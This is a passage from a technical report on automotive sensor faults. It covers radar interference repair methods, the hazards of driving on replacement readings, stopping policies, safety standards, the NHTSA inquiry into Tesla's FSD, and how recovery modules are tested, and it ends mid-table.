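The radar has to find a burst before repairing it. The Texas Instruments chip does this in two passes. It first calculates the average size of the samples in a sweep and the average change from one sample to the next. It then multiplies these averages by set factors to get thresholds, and marks the samples that exceed them. Measuring the changes helps because the strong reflection from the car's own bumper varies slowly, while a burst rises and falls quickly.

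This method can fail when the burst is long, because the burst raises the average used to set the threshold. Suppose that normal samples have a size of 1, the burst has a size of 10 and the threshold is three times the average. If the burst covers 4 of 100 samples, the average is 1.36 and the threshold is 4.1, so the chip detects the burst. If it covers 40 samples, the average is 4.6 and the threshold is 13.8, so the chip misses it.

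Yang and Mani describe another check for receivers that can distinguish positive from negative frequencies. With a rising sweep, a real object always gives a positive frequency, because an echo can't return before the radar has sent the signal. A sudden rise in energy at negative frequencies is therefore probably interference. This check can reveal bursts too weak to stand out in the samples.

### Why zeroing leaves false peaks

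The simplest repair replaces the damaged samples with zeros. Suppose a sweep has 100 samples and contains the tone of one car, which fits exactly into one cell of the Fourier transform. The software sets ten consecutive samples to zero.

| Cells away from the car | Undamaged signal | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.2 |

Zeroing removes the burst, but it also removes ten samples of the car's tone. A piece of tone that short contains many frequencies, so removing it creates a false signal in cells that should be empty. Suppose a pedestrian stands five cells beyond the car and returns an echo with a twentieth of the car's amplitude. The pedestrian's peak is 5 in the undamaged signal and about 4.5 after zeroing, while the car's false signal in that cell is 6.4, which can hide the pedestrian.

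Oswald and Pernkopf (2025) explain in *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* that zeroing also causes errors in speed. The number of zeroed samples varies from sweep to sweep, so the height of the car's peak varies too, and the second Fourier transform turns this variation into false signals at other speeds. If a random half of 128 sweeps lose ten samples each, the car's peak has a height of 90 in those sweeps and 100 in the others, which creates a false background about 47 decibels below the car's peak.

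Texas Instruments offers two improvements on plain zeroing. Its chip can fade the signal out and back in around the burst, which makes the false peaks smaller. It can also draw a straight line from the last good sample before the burst to the first good one after it. The company considers this better than fading. The strongest echoes usually come from nearby objects, whose tones have low frequencies and change little over a few samples, so the line fits them well. It fits the faster tone of a distant pedestrian poorly, but it removes most of the false signal that would have hidden that pedestrian.

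### Predicting samples from their neighbours

An autoregressive model also works for faster tones. It predicts each sample from the q samples before it:

x̂(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a_q x(n−q)

The software finds the coefficients a₁ to a_q by least squares, choosing the values that give the smallest total squared error on the undamaged samples. *Automotive Radar Mutual Interference Mitigation Based on Hough Transform in Time-Frequency Domain* (2023) divides the signal into narrow frequency bands and fits a separate model to each.

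For a single tone without noise, two coefficients are enough. If the tone repeats every 12 samples, the model is

x̂(n) = 1.732x(n−1) − x(n−2)

If the last two good samples are 0.5 and 0.866, the model predicts 1.0, then 0.866, then 0.5. These are the missing values, so the false peaks disappear.

In practice, noise makes the coefficients slightly wrong, and the error grows with the length of the gap. If the true tone repeats every 12 samples but the fitted tone repeats every 12.5, the prediction falls behind by 1.2 degrees per sample. After four samples, the error is at most 8% of the tone's amplitude. After 50 samples, it can be as large as the amplitude, so the prediction is no better than replacing the sample with zero. Each additional object adds a tone, which requires two more coefficients.

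*Matrix-Pencil Approach-Based Interference Mitigation for FMCW Radar Systems* (2021) uses the same property of the signal more directly, by estimating the tones from the undamaged samples and calculating the missing samples as the sum of those tones.

Radar repair has two advantages over recovering a lost gap reading in cruise control. The radar can wait a few microseconds for the sweep to end, so it can use good samples from both sides of the interference burst. The burst's position within the sweep also does not depend on the echoes, so the lost samples are close to missing completely at random, which is rare for vehicle faults. Over a whole drive, however, interference is most common in dense traffic, when the car has the most objects to track.

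### Removing the burst without leaving a gap

Oswald and Pernkopf remove interference with the fractional Fourier transform instead of cutting out a stretch of samples. Interference from a crossing sweep is a tone whose frequency steadily rises or falls, and the transform can turn such a tone into a narrow peak. The software tries many rates of frequency change, finds the one that gives the highest peak, sets that peak to zero, and repeats until no strong peak is left. Each step removes only a small part of the echoes, however long the burst was.

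They tested this on 250 simulated recordings of 128 sweeps each, with one to three interfering radars and up to 20 objects. The strongest object could be 60 decibels stronger than the weakest. The slopes were similar enough that a burst crossing the receiver's full bandwidth would cover at least roughly 30% of the samples, compared with about four samples in the Texas Instruments example. This made the test much harder for zeroing than a test with short bursts would be.

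Even when the exact samples to remove were known, zeroing them allowed most real objects to be detected but also produced many false detections. With a realistic burst detector, zeroing did worse than a simple filter that takes the median across neighbouring sweeps. The fractional transform did best on all six measures, including detection rate and false alarms.

### Restoring the map with a neural network

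A neural network can instead learn to turn a damaged range-Doppler map into a clean one. *RIME-Net* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains one without matching pairs of damaged and clean maps. One network turns damaged maps into clean-looking ones, another turns them back, and training penalizes differences between the original maps and the ones turned back. A further network then strengthens weak objects that the cleaning has faded.

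Shi and colleagues compared the system with six other networks on simulated data and on recordings from a Texas Instruments radar. The table shows four of the seven networks. SINR is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, and average precision is a detection score like the one used for the camera networks.

| Network | SINR, severe interference | Average precision, mild | Average precision, severe | False positive rate, severe |
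|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | 10.2 dB | 73.8% | 66.4% | 8.4% |
| U-Net | 12.9 dB | 77.3% | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| ResNet | 15.1 dB | 86.3% | 78.4% | 6.7% |
| RIME-Net | 19.5 dB | 90.5% | 85.2% | 5.5% |

RIME-Net had the best result in every column, but the comparison doesn't include zeroing, an autoregressive model or the unrepaired map. It therefore can't show how much a network improves on the low-compute repairs that radar chips already offer.

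It is also unclear from their definition whether the false positive rates are percentages of map cells or of possible objects. If they are percentages of cells, a rate of 5.5% on a 128 × 128 map means about 900 false detections, far too many for automatic braking.

### How repair can lose a pedestrian

Some of the networks damaged the objects they were meant to recover. Shi and colleagues report that, in one severely disturbed example, DnCNN blurred the map so much that the target was unrecognizable. U-Net's map was clearer, but it showed the target in the wrong place and contained obvious artefacts. Reconstructed camera views can also look cleaner but be less accurate.

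SINR may hardly register such a loss. Oswald and Pernkopf calculate it as

SINR = 10 log₁₀(average power in object cells / average power in all other cells)

Suppose a map contains a car with a power of 1,000 and a pedestrian with a power of 1. If the repair deletes the pedestrian and leaves everything else unchanged, the average power in the object cells falls from 500.5 to 500, so the SINR drops by only 0.004 decibels.

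The error vector magnitude, which Oswald and Pernkopf also report, is better suited to this case because it divides the error in each object cell by the true value before averaging. The car has an error of 0 and the deleted pedestrian an error of 1, so the score is 0.5, which clearly indicates a problem.

A small average error over the whole map can be misleading in the same way, because most cells contain no object. Oswald, Kulmer and Pernkopf (2026), in *On the Fractional Fourier Transform for FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation*, found that zeroing could have a low mean squared error and still give poor object detection. It would therefore be useful to report the detection rate for weak objects separately, especially those close to a strong one.

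### Finding out what the clean signal was

In traffic, nobody can record the same sweep both with and without interference. Shi and colleagues therefore recorded clean maps separately, using the same radar with no interferer, and added simulated maps. This works for training that doesn't require matching pairs of clean and corrupted maps. But measuring the error of a repaired map requires a clean map of the same scene, and their results don't separate simulated from measured data.

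Simulation provides an exact ground truth, but only for the effects it includes. Oswald and Pernkopf left out interference that arrives by several paths, as well as bursts strong enough to overload the receiver. In their later paper with Kulmer, they also repaired one disturbed frame from a real recording and compared it with the next, undisturbed frame, assuming that the objects had not moved. The maps from the two frames matched closely, but a single pair can't show how often the repair would miss a weak object.

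Another way to test a repair method is to start from a clean recording. Neemat, Krasnov and Yarovoy (2019), in *An Interference Mitigation Technique for FMCW Radar Using Beat-Frequencies Interpolation*, processed undisturbed data as if part of it were damaged, then compared the result with the original. Their interpolation worked better than setting the affected samples to zero, though they did not use a car radar. This kind of test uses real echoes and noise, and the correct answer is known. However, it tests only how well the software fills a gap, not whether it can find the damaged samples.

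Switching real interferers on and off tests the whole system. Longman and colleagues did this one radar at a time, with metal reflectors as targets. But the reflectors stood still and returned strong, steady echoes, unlike a pedestrian walking between parked cars. In the outdoor test they compared with their simulation, they also placed weak interferers 5 to 15 metres away to imitate stronger ones at 55 to 165 metres.

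*Performance Evaluation of Multi-Modal Radar Signal Processing in Dense Co-Existent Environments* describes a test closer to real traffic, with interfering radars mounted on another vehicle at a proving ground. The test car also carried LiDAR and a stereo camera. Sensors like these could show whether an object missing from the repaired radar map was really there, but they can't supply the undamaged radar samples.

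### Repair in production radars

Texas Instruments builds burst detection, zeroing, fading and straight-line interpolation into the hardware of its AWR294x chip. The company says the repair takes only a few extra processing cycles. RIME-Net needs about 16 milliseconds per map on a powerful desktop graphics card. That is fast enough for 30 maps a second, but it is little indication of how fast RIME-Net would run on a radar chip. Texas Instruments advises weighing the benefit of a more complex repair against the computing it requires.

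The company's notes describe what the chips can do, but not which cars use these functions or how often they activate on the road. Outsiders can't easily find out from the radar's output either. Two of the three radars that Longman and colleagues tested supplied only finished detections, so the researchers couldn't inspect the samples behind them. But Yang and Mani describe quality data that the chip can attach to each sweep, which tracking software could use to rely less on detections from heavily repaired sweeps.

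Overdevest, Koppelaar and colleagues write in *Neurally Augmented Deep Unfolding for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* that simple methods are "still effective today", but they expect crowded radio bands to require more sophisticated ones. *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (2025) explains that in dense traffic the interference often overlaps the echo in both time and frequency, so software can't reliably separate them.

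Avoiding interference could then help more than repairing it. In Longman and colleagues' motorway simulations, the detection rate stayed above 95% in light traffic but fell below 20% in the worst cases, when traffic was denser and most vehicles had radars. Assigning each radar its own time and frequency slots kept the rate high, but this requires the radars to share a clock and manufacturers to agree on a scheme. The simulations didn't test how much of the lost detection rate repairing damaged samples would recover.

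## The risks of acting on replaced readings, and when to stop instead

A replacement value can cause harm while the controller is using it, and so can the switch back to the live sensor afterwards. The table lists the main hazards, with examples from the recovery systems in the earlier sections.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | Example from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stale value | The replacement describes a situation that has since changed. | With the radar silent, the cruise control's forecast stays at 30 metres while the true gap shrinks to 18. |
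| Pull towards normal driving | The module turns an unusual situation into a typical one. | TRACER's limits come from steady traffic, so real emergency braking would look like an attack. |
| False activation | The module discards a correct reading that was a warning. | On ice, the car-following filter could reject the true speed because the car slows less than the model predicts. |
| Invented or missing objects | A reconstruction adds something that isn't there or omits something that is. | M²-Occ restored the road behind the car but scored worse on pedestrians than no repair at all. |
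| Self-confirming error | The module checks its estimate against data that contain the same error. | In Choi and colleagues' module, each reset copies a drifting position into the virtual sensor. |
| Jump on return | The controller's input changes abruptly when the live reading comes back. | After two silent seconds, the cruise control's gap shortens by 12 metres in one step. |

Stale values and a bias towards normal driving do the most harm in emergencies, when the situation differs most from the last good reading and from the training data. Stale values hardly affect radar repair, because good samples lie within microseconds of the damaged ones, but the repair can still erase a pedestrian from the data. The Lexus's network has no gate, so it can't switch abruptly between two sources, but a wrong forward speed still made the car's path unstable. The risk of failing to see a person is highest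 when a camera is missing, because the other cameras may not show that person at all.

Reducing one hazard often increases another, as with the choice of an alarm threshold. Smoothing the jump in readings when a sensor returns has the same problem. Suppose the cruise control fades the radar back in over one second instead of switching at once. Halfway through the fade, the true gap is about 11 metres but the forecast is still 30, so the controller receives about 21. It would be safer to accept the radar reading immediately when it is shorter than the forecast and fade it in only when it is longer, but a false echo from a nearby object would then cause hard braking.

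### Giving the planner a range

Most of the modules in these cases output a single value. Even Tsai and colleagues' distance corrector, which starts from a forecast with a spread, sends on one distance. If the module also supplied its uncertainty, the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, could prepare for the unfavourable end of the range:

planning distance = estimate − k × standard deviation

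If the estimated gap is 40 metres, the standard deviation is 2 metres and k is 2, the planner acts as if the gap were 36 metres. If the standard deviation grows to 5 metres during the outage, the planning distance falls to 30 metres, and the car drops back gradually without a separate decision to stop. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true gap would be shorter than the planning distance about 2% of the time. A larger k lowers that percentage but makes the car slow down unnecessarily more often.

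Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, apply a related idea to a full-size racing car. Their software predicts how the car will respond to its controls, and when the predictions turn out wrong, it lowers the acceleration, braking and cornering it permits. It multiplies the normal limits by

(μ / μ_ref) × ψ × exp(−λε)

Here μ/μ_ref is the estimated grip of the road relative to a reference value, ψ is an adjustment for tyre temperature, ε is the prediction error and λ sets how strongly that error lowers the limits. If λε is 0.2, the last factor is 0.82, so the limits fall by 18%.

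Shan and colleagues tested this by recreating a spin from a real race in simulation. Adjusting for prediction error, tyre temperature or both prevented the spin. The peak slip angle was 4.0 degrees when adjusting for prediction error alone, 2.3 for tyre temperature alone and 1.4 for both, but the car left the corner more slowly when adjusting for both.

The method needs live readings, because software can detect a wrong prediction only by comparing it with a measurement. While a sensor provides no readings, nothing updates ε for the quantity it measured. A recovery module therefore has to estimate its uncertainty in advance, from how its errors grew in earlier tests.

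### When the range is too narrow

Giving the planner an uncertainty range helps little if the range is too narrow. In the lost-gap example, the filter predicts a gap of 30 metres after two seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. If the planner subtracts two standard deviations (k = 2), it plans for a gap of 28.4 metres, but the true gap is 18 metres. It would need k = 15 to allow for the true gap. A range this narrow may even be worse than none, because a planner that receives no range might apply a large fixed margin.

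A correct standard deviation can mislead too. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of a 30-metre gap and a 10% chance of an 18-metre one, the average is 28.8 metres and the standard deviation is 3.6. Two standard deviations below the average is 21.6 metres, which is still longer than the dangerous 18-metre gap. The planner needs the two possibilities separately, or at least a low quantile such as the 5% quantile, which here is 18 metres. Tsai and colleagues' forecaster already produces such quantiles.

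The planner can also assume the worst the other driver could do, instead of using probabilities. In the lost-gap example, suppose the leading car started to brake at 8 metres per second squared just as the radar cut out. From 20 metres per second, it would stop in 25 metres. With the original gap of 30 metres, the following car would have 55 metres to stop.

| Following car's braking | Its stopping distance | Latest time to start braking |
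|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 1.5 s after the radar falls silent |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 0.25 s after the radar falls silent |

One rule is to keep driving on a replaced reading only while the car could still stop in the worst case. This is safe if the assumed worst case is severe enough, but it makes the car brake in nearly every longer outage, even though the car ahead usually hasn't slowed down. A second sensor that confirms, even roughly, that the gap to the car ahead is stable would prevent most of that braking.

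### Which false perceptions led to collisions

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured what happens when a controller acts on wrong information. They altered the information about other vehicles just before it reached the controller, which is also where a wrong replacement would arrive. They did not test a recovery module.

In the simulation, an automated car starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach on a one-way cross street at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicts when the junction will be free, chooses the nearest gap that the car can reach in time, and adjusts the car's speed to meet it. A run ends when the car has crossed, has collided, or has stopped permanently because it found no safe gap.

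The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection software switched on. Both groups had ordinary sensor error. The table shows the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) relative to the first group. The last column follows from the paper's regression results.

| Injected error | What the controller receives | Relative odds | Runs with a collision |
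|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary sensor error only | 1 | 1.3% |
| Missed detection | One real car is absent | 5.2 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | No cars in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 | 3.2% |
| Phantom | A car that doesn't exist | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| Delay | Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| Distance error | All distances to the junction wrong by the same percentage | 1.5 | 1.9% |

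Hidden vehicles led to the most collisions. This supports marking a failed camera's view as unseen, because vehicles there would be hidden from a planner that treats the blank area as free road. Distance errors were the only type without a statistically significant effect, but they also had the fewest runs, and the data are compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds to almost a tripling.

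In the study, phantom objects doubled the odds of a collision, so adding an object that isn't there can be dangerous. This is possibly because the car passes up a clear gap in traffic to avoid the phantom and times its arrival for a worse one. The study also misses some of the harm phantoms do, since a car that waits forever at the junction counts as having avoided a collision.

A delay of 0.29 seconds didn't significantly change the odds, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them. A car at 54 km/h travels 4.4 metres in the shorter delay and 8.7 metres in the longer one. A stale value may therefore do little harm until its error exceeds the controller's safety margin.

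The direction of an error mattered as much as its size. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Hiding or inventing the first car raised the odds sixfold, but doing the same with the third car lowered them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the junction and the traffic. A recovery module's average error is a poor guide to its risk if errors of the same size can have such different results.

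The table understates how dangerous an error is when one is present. In half of the test conditions, the software decided at the start of each run whether to inject an error that would last the whole run. The probability of an error ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so about 82% of these runs had no injected error. Overall, about 4.8% of these runs had a collision. If the error-free runs had collisions at the normal rate, roughly one in five of the runs with an error ended in a collision.

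The same calculation casts doubt on the study's other measure, the closest distance between the automated car and the crossing traffic. This distance averaged 8.62 metres without injection and 1.73 metres less in the group with lasting errors. If the 18% of runs with an error accounted for the whole difference, the cars in those runs would have had to come 9.5 metres closer on average, which is more than the average distance without injection. Something else must have differed between the groups. The collision results look more reliable, because the odds of a collision were close to normal when errors were rare and rose as errors became more frequent, but the unexplained difference could affect them too.

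The exact odds also apply only to one junction and a deliberately simple controller. Software that remembers a car it detected half a second ago would handle a brief missed detection better.

### How long a stop takes

The time needed to stop gives a minimum for how long a replacement value must remain usable. A car at 100 km/h travels at 27.8 metres per second. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, then

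stopping time = 27.8 / 4 = 6.9 seconds

stopping distance = 27.8² / (2 × 4) ≈ 96 metres

Tsai and colleagues tested their distance corrector offline on forecasts of 0.32 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time a car takes to stop from 100 km/h. The comparison is a little unfair, because the corrector makes a new forecast every cycle and recovered from some longer attacks in the stop-sign trials. But most of its failures in those trials came in attacks of about 3 seconds. After braking for 3 seconds from 100 km/h, a car is still travelling at 57 km/h and needs another 31 metres to stop.

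Lower speeds make the task much easier:

| Speed | Time to stop at 4 m/s² | Distance | Distance travelled in 0.32 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 6.9 s | 96 m | 8.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 24 m | 4.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.1 s | 9 m | 2.7 m |

Braking at 8 metres per second squared would halve the time and distance from 100 km/h, to 3.5 seconds and 48 metres, but it would give the driver behind much less time to react. A car that slows down when a sensor first becomes doubtful has less need to brake this hard if the sensor then fails.

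### Using replacement values only to stop

One cautious policy would be to use replacement values only while the car comes to a stop. The main argument for this is that errors grow with time, and stopping limits how long they can grow. Engineers can calculate the longest stop in advance and test the module for that long, whereas a module that lets the car continue its trip has no such limit. Stopping also requires less from the replacement values, because the car needs its speed, its heading and the course of its lane but doesn't have to judge gaps for overtaking or turning. And as the car slows, any remaining error can do less damage.

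However, the policy fails for brief faults. Radar interference lasts less than a microsecond and can recur throughout a drive, so a car that stopped for every repaired burst would be useless and dangerous. The policy also wouldn't have worked for the Lexus, which had no sideslip sensor for its controller and always relied on an estimate. Every false alarm would also cause an unnecessary stop.

Stopping can also be unsafe, especially in a motorway lane, and reaching the hard shoulder may require a lane change past traffic that the failed sensor used to detect. If the replacement readings are good enough for that lane change, they may be good enough to reach the next exit at low speed.

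A better rule would depend on what the car has lost and for how long. The car could drive on normally through a gap so short that even the worst case changes little, such as a single missed radar reading. In a longer gap it would slow down, and it would begin braking to a stop while the replaced readings were still usable for long enough to finish. Engineers would need to know how long that is, which Wang and colleagues, for example, never measured for their cruise-control filter. Where nobody has measured it, there is a strong case for stopping early.

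### What standards and regulations require

ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in car electronics, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. In the lost-gap example, an unavoidable crash can count as the hazardous event, which makes the interval 1.5 seconds for a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car must detect the fault and start braking within that time. TRACER took 8.7 seconds to respond to a stuck speed reading, but that was in steady traffic, where the interval would be longer.

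The standard also requires designers to define a *safe state*, a way of operating without unreasonable risk. If the vehicle can't reach that state quickly enough, they must specify an emergency operation that keeps it safe until it does. Using a replacement value while the vehicle comes to a stop fits this description well.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a recovery module can work as designed and still return a typical value in an unusual situation. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which comes from a system's limits rather than a fault. Another example is a camera's poor performance in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, such as how to show that training data are adequate. None of the three documents sets a general limit, in seconds or metres, on how long a vehicle may rely on a replacement value, so the manufacturer has to derive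 and justify one for its own vehicle.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. If such a system can't continue, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, slowing down in its lane while aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre normally starts no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, though it may start at once after a severe failure. A car that held a speed of 100 km/h for those 10 seconds and then braked at 4 metres per second squared would travel 278 metres before braking and 374 metres in all, over 17 seconds. A replacement value used throughout this process would have to remain usable for all 17 seconds.

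The regulation also requires systems to detect conditions that shorten their sensors' range and to compensate, for example by slowing down. The UN has been preparing broader rules for all kinds of automated driving systems. A working party agreed on a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, which had planned to vote on it in June. The draft relies heavily on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. The evidence for a recovery module would therefore become part of that argument.

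### A racing car's rules for lost sensors

Shan and colleagues give unusually explicit rules for when to stop. Their car reached 256 km/h in the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League. A separate safety program monitored the sensors that track the car's motion and position, including an external Kistler speed sensor.

| What the program finds | Response |
|---|---|
| No data from the inertial measurement unit | Emergency stop |
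| No wheel speed | Emergency stop |
| No position from either satellites or LiDAR | Emergency stop |
| No data from the Kistler sensor | Reduced speed |
| Kistler speed far from the wheel speed or the estimated speed | Emergency stop |
| Satellite and LiDAR positions both far from the predictions | Emergency stop |
| Smaller deviation in any sensor | Reduced speed |

A deviation rule applies only when a set share of recent readings exceeds the threshold, so a single outlier doesn't stop the car. If several rules apply, the car follows the strictest one. In an emergency stop, it brakes immediately and keeps its heading as far as possible.

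If the Kistler sensor sends no readings, the car slows down, but if its readings appear badly wrong, the car stops. Shan and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a wrong speed may already have corrupted the car's estimate of its own motion, while a missing one still lets the car use its other sensors. The Kistler sensor may also be right, and may disagree with the wheel speeds because the wheels are slipping. The program stops the car without first trying to find out which reading to replace.

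The rules treat satellite positioning and LiDAR as backups for each other, so the car can lose either one without stopping. They provide no backup for the inertial unit or the wheel-speed signal. A road car would need different rules, because braking hard in a straight line is more acceptable on a closed circuit than on a bend in traffic, and because these rules don't cover the loss of the sensors' view of other vehicles.

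### Patents on predicted and last known data

Two patent documents describe how a road vehicle might combine replacing corrupted readings with stopping. Companies sought to protect these methods, but the documents are not evidence that any car uses them.

*Systems And Methods For Implementing An Autonomous Vehicle Response To Sensor Failure* (Batts, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a patent application by the supplier Aptiv, describes a vehicle that counts the sensors whose data have become doubtful and can give important sensors more weight. If the count is below a chosen threshold, the vehicle relies on the remaining sensors. Otherwise, it heads for a safe place such as the hard shoulder or a service station. If every sensor is doubtful, one version navigates there using the last data from before confidence dropped, and another asks nearby vehicles for information about the road.

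The last known shape of the road and position of the shoulder stay accurate, so the vehicle can follow them for as long as it can estimate its own movement, but the last known positions of other cars go out of date within a second or two. Driving to a nearby shoulder using only this data might be reasonable on an empty road, but driving to a service station several kilometres away would mean ignoring all traffic on the way.

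*Handling input data errors in an autonomous vehicle* (2023), US patent 11,691,637, covers a chain of programs in which each program's output feeds the next. When an input is missing or unusable, the system predicts it from earlier data or calculates it from another sensor, for example by deriving acceleration from a series of speed readings. The program that uses the prediction attaches a flag to its output. The next program then changes its thresholds or confidence scores, and can pass the flag on.

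The flag fixes a weakness of the AUTOSAR arrangement, in which a program can receive a substitute without a warning. But a flag carries less information than a range, and the patent's claims don't specify which way the thresholds should move. Raising the confidence required to report an obstacle makes a program miss more real ones, while lowering it produces more false reports. It is probably safer to require more evidence that the road is clear and less evidence that something is in the way, although this causes more unnecessary braking.

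In the same patent, the main computer also sends the vehicle's controls a driving decision and an *exit path* at regular intervals. The exit path is a series of commands that should bring the vehicle safely to a stop. If the computer then appears to have failed, the controls carry out the last exit path they received. This stop doesn't depend on replacement values because the computer planned it before the failure. But the vehicle can't react to anything new during the stop, which would take almost seven seconds from 100 km/h at moderate braking.

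### The inquiry into Tesla's driving system

Slowing down, widening the margin and stopping all depend on the car detecting that its sensors have deteriorated. The US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns this detection. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, and the inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

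Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, and it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. When the agency reviewed Tesla's answers, it found more crashes of the same kind. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Nascimento and colleagues call this error a missed detection, and it led to the most collisions in their simulation.

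Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. The company has said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars. The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have caused crashes to be under-reported for part of the period.

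In its letter of July 2, NHTSA requested test results for photon counting and all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It hasn't concluded that removing the radar caused the crashes. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by the news site Electrek, gives August 12 as Tesla's deadline, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for missing it. According to the report, the inquiry also covers a 2024 change to FSD's visibility warning, from red with a sound to silent yellow. In late July, the engineering analysis was still open.

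The letter also requires Tesla to explain what FSD does between detecting poor visibility and handing over to the driver. Tesla must list the conditions in which the system stays engaged and those in which it disengages, and state whether it slows down, brakes or steers before disengaging.

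## How recovery modules are tested against the truth

To decide how long a car may drive on replacement values, an engineer must know how quickly those values become inaccurate. Measuring this requires the correct values, or ground truth, which aren't available in ordinary driving because a car uses replacements only when it has no reading it can trust. Researchers therefore run tests in which they have the correct values but withhold them from the recovery module.

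### Where the correct value comes from

The most common method is to record working sensors, add artificial faults to the recording, and use the original as the correct answer. This takes little effort and lets researchers test many modules on exactly the same fault. But it covers only the faults they think to add, at the times they choose. Wang and colleagues found no public recordings of connected automated vehicles with sensor faults, so they wrote a program that adds faults at random times. Real faults, however, tend to happen at difficult moments. For example, a loose plug might fail every time the car brakes hard. If the car brakes hard for 2 seconds of a 200-second test, only about 1% of randomly timed faults will begin during the braking.

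Researchers can also hide a working sensor's data from the software, as Lin and colleagues did with whole cameras. This removes real information from a real scene. But it doesn't test how the module handles a failing camera that freezes, blurs or sends half an image, and the module doesn't have to work out which camera has failed. Lin and colleagues scored the result against an occupancy grid, which they made by combining LiDAR scans from several moments and fitting a surface through the points. The grid is therefore also a reconstruction wherever no laser pulse landed.

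A more accurate instrument on the same car can provide reference values under real driving conditions. Brandt and colleagues compared the Lexus network's estimates with a reference value for the sideslip angle. Such instruments are expensive, so few cars carry them. They must also share a clock with the car's own sensors, because at 30 metres per second, a clock difference of 50 milliseconds makes a correct position look 1.5 metres wrong.

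Simulation gives the exact value of every quantity it models, even in crashes that nobody would stage with real cars. But it leaves out any effect the programmer didn't include, so the cruise-control filter's test was easier than real driving.

The pseudo-ground truth that Tsai and colleagues used can't reveal an error that their depth camera always makes. Most tests that add faults to real recordings have the same weakness, because the recordings come from ordinary, imperfect sensors.

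The researchers created the faults in every case in the table. A more realistic test would mount a sensor with a real fault, such as a camera with a cracked lens, next to a healthy one of the same type.

| Case | Source of faults | Ground truth | Metric | Test on clean data | Closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-control filter | Spikes, noise, offsets and drifts added by a program | Simulated car | Detection score only | For the detector only | No |
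| TRACER | Simulated cyberattacks | Simulated traffic | Average gap and speed error | No, every recovery trial had an attack | Partly, its own speeds determine the later gaps in simulation |
| Virtual sensors on drones and rovers | Code that changes the readings | The vehicle's actual state | Error within a limit for a set time | 20 missions | Yes, including two real vehicles |
| Lexus sideslip network | Noise, offsets, averages and scaling added by a program | Reference lateral speed or sideslip angle | Squared error, path of the car | Yes, on recordings | Yes, one car |
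| QCar 2 distance correction | Offsets, low confidence and blackouts, plus a patch over the stop sign | Clean readings from the same camera | RMSE, average absolute error, successful stops | No error published | Yes, 30 stops per condition |
| M²-Occ | Hidden cameras | Grid built from LiDAR scans | Intersection over union | Yes | No |
| Radar repair with the fractional Fourier transform | Simulated interference | Simulated clean signal | Detection rate, false alarms, signal quality | No, every recording had interference | No |

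Only the Lexus network and the drone and rover modules have both a clean-data test and a full closed-loop test.

### Why a small average error can hide a crash

Let e be the replacement value minus the true value. The two usual summaries are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

MAE = average of |e|

RMSE = √(average of e²)

RMSE squares the errors, so it gives large ones more weight than MAE does. For errors of 1, 1 and 4 metres, the MAE is 2 metres and the RMSE is 2.4. The choice of metric can change which method looks better. Under weak corruption in Tsai and colleagues' test, the neural forecaster SOFTS had a lower RMSE than Chronos-2 (0.207 against 0.229) but a higher MAE (0.171 against 0.151). Chronos-2 was closer on average, but its errors varied more in size.

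Neither measure accounts for the direction or timing of an error. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and measures the gap ten times a second. It brakes at a steady 4 metres per second squared as soon as a reading is 55 metres or less. Stopping takes 50 metres, so with correct readings it stops 5 metres before the obstacle. The table shows the effect of four kinds of error, assuming the occasional errors come at the worst moment.

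| Error in the gap | RMSE | MAE | Largest overestimate | Longest time more than 5 m too long | Result |
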